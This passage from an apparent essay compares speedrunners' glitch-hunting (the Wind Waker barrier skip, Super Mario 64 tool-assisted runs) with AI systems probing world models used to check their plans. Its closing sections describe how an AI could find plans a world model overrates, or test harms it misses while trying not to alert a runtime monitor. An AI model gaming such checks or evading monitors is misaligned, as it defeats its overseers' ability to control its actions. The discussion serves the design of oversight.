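Speedrunners manage much more than this because they get feedback as they go. Suppose a trick requires the player to press or not press one button correctly on each of 60 frames. There are 2⁶⁰ possible sequences, about 10¹⁸. But if the player can save the game after every frame and see whether the last input helped, they need at most two tries per frame, or 120 in all. The *Q\*bert* agent had a weaker form of feedback, since small changes that raised its score carried over to the next round.

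Few glitches give such clear feedback at every step, but programs have begun to do well with the feedback available. A member of the TASVideos forum reported that Scattershot, a program that searches for faster inputs in *Super Mario 64*, had easily beaten the people who make tool-assisted runs on the level Whomp's Fortress.

### Barrier Skip

In *The Legend of Zelda: The Wind Waker*, a magical barrier blocks a bridge to the last part of the game. Players knew that a way past it would cut hours of tasks out of a speedrun, but for years nobody found one.

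In August 2016 a player called Girtana1 claimed to have got past the barrier in the high-definition version of *Wind Waker*. The community was sceptical, according to Kotaku, because the video showed the hero on the far side but not how he got there. Another player, LinkOscuro, then got through as well, but neither could explain how. Kotaku's *One Glitch Just Completely Changed Wind Waker HD Speedrunning* reports that Girtana1 got through again in early 2017 while running software that recorded the controller's inputs. Using the recording, players found within about a day that they could get through by lining up with a nearby wall and sliding into the barrier at high speed.

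This did not work in the original GameCube version, where the hero cannot move fast enough. Kotaku Australia reports that players eventually found a different method for that version, using a trick that lets the hero fire unlimited arrows. If he fires enough of them inside the castle, the game runs short of memory and removes the barrier. According to Zelda Dungeon's *Wind Waker Barrier Skip Finally Discovered*, finding this method took 17 years.

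The 17 years are not enough to conclude that the error was extremely hard to find, because the figure does not account for how many people were trying, for how many hours, or with what tools. In the high-definition version, less than a day of attempts with a recording achieved more than months of attempts without one. The barrier also had at least two unrelated weaknesses, so designers could not use the time it took to find one of them to estimate how long the barrier would hold.

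### Why lists of glitches give no error rate

Calculating an error rate requires both the number of errors found and the amount of searching done. Lists of glitches give only the number of errors. They leave out failed searches, such as a week spent running into a wall without getting through.

Players also put far more effort into popular games. Rock Paper Shotgun's *How Tool-Assisted Speedrunning Reveals The Inner-Life Of Video Games* describes a *Super Mario 64* player who works with a team of 12 others and in 2014 collected a coin that players had been unable to reach for 12 years. An obscure game with just as many errors might have only three known ones.

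Dividing the number of known glitches by the size of the program doesn't solve this. The figures from Forward and colleagues give about 4 known glitches per thousand lines of code for *Super Mario Bros.* and about 0.2 for *Super Mario 64*. The difference is little evidence that the later game was twenty times better made, because the first figure is based on lines of assembly language, where each line does very little, and the second on lines in a reconstruction written mostly in C. Neither figure accounts for how long people searched.

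The lists could also be too short. Forward and colleagues say that glitch hunters seldom use the automated methods of security researchers, such as feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs. They mostly start from isolated reports of strange behaviour and try to recreate it by studying how the game works. A systematic search by modern AI might find many more glitches in the same four games.

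People who build world models could collect better data by having two teams search the same model separately, record all their attempts and compare results. If one team finds 40 errors, the other finds 50 and 20 are on both lists, the first team found 20 of the second team's 50, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the errors, there are about 100, including 30 that neither team has found. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones. This method doesn't work with speedrunners, because they share their discoveries and build on them.

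### The tools of a speedrunner and of an AI

Even a good error rate for games would describe only the errors people can find with a speedrunner's tools, which go beyond save states and frame-by-frame play. In TASVideos' *Any other TAS tools aside from Frame Advance and Savestates?*, an experienced member says that any method is allowed, including taking the game's code apart, as long as the inputs work on an unmodified copy of the emulator.

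| | Speedrunner | AI that searches a world model |
|---|---|---|
| Going back after a mistake | Loads a save state | Restarts the model from any state, if it has a copy; cannot undo an action in the world |
| Seeing how it works | Reads the memory and the code | Depends on what the designers allow; may have helped to write the model |
| Number of attempts | Limited mainly by patience and computing power | Limited by computing power and by any cap on submissions |
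| Feedback | Sees at once whether a trick works, and the emulator is usually right about the console | Sees whether a plan scores well or passes, but not whether it would work in the world |

An AI with its own copy of the model has most of what a speedrunner uses to find glitches, and it can keep searching after a person would get bored. It needs only the model's scores to find plans that the model rates too highly.

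An AI deliberately looking for a harm that the world model misses has a harder task than a speedrunner. Searching the model can't reveal what it leaves out, so unless the AI already knows of such a harm, it has to experiment in the real world, where a failed attempt might alert a runtime monitor. A speedrunner can reload the game after a failed attempt and try again many times without anyone noticing.

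Designers can also decide how much the AI sees. If it has no copy of the model and is told only "pass" or "fail", it learns at most one bit from each submission. Even so, 60 submissions can at best single out one of 2⁶⁰ possibilities, as in the single-button trick. A counterexample can reveal much more at once, but an honest AI also needs one to repair its plan.
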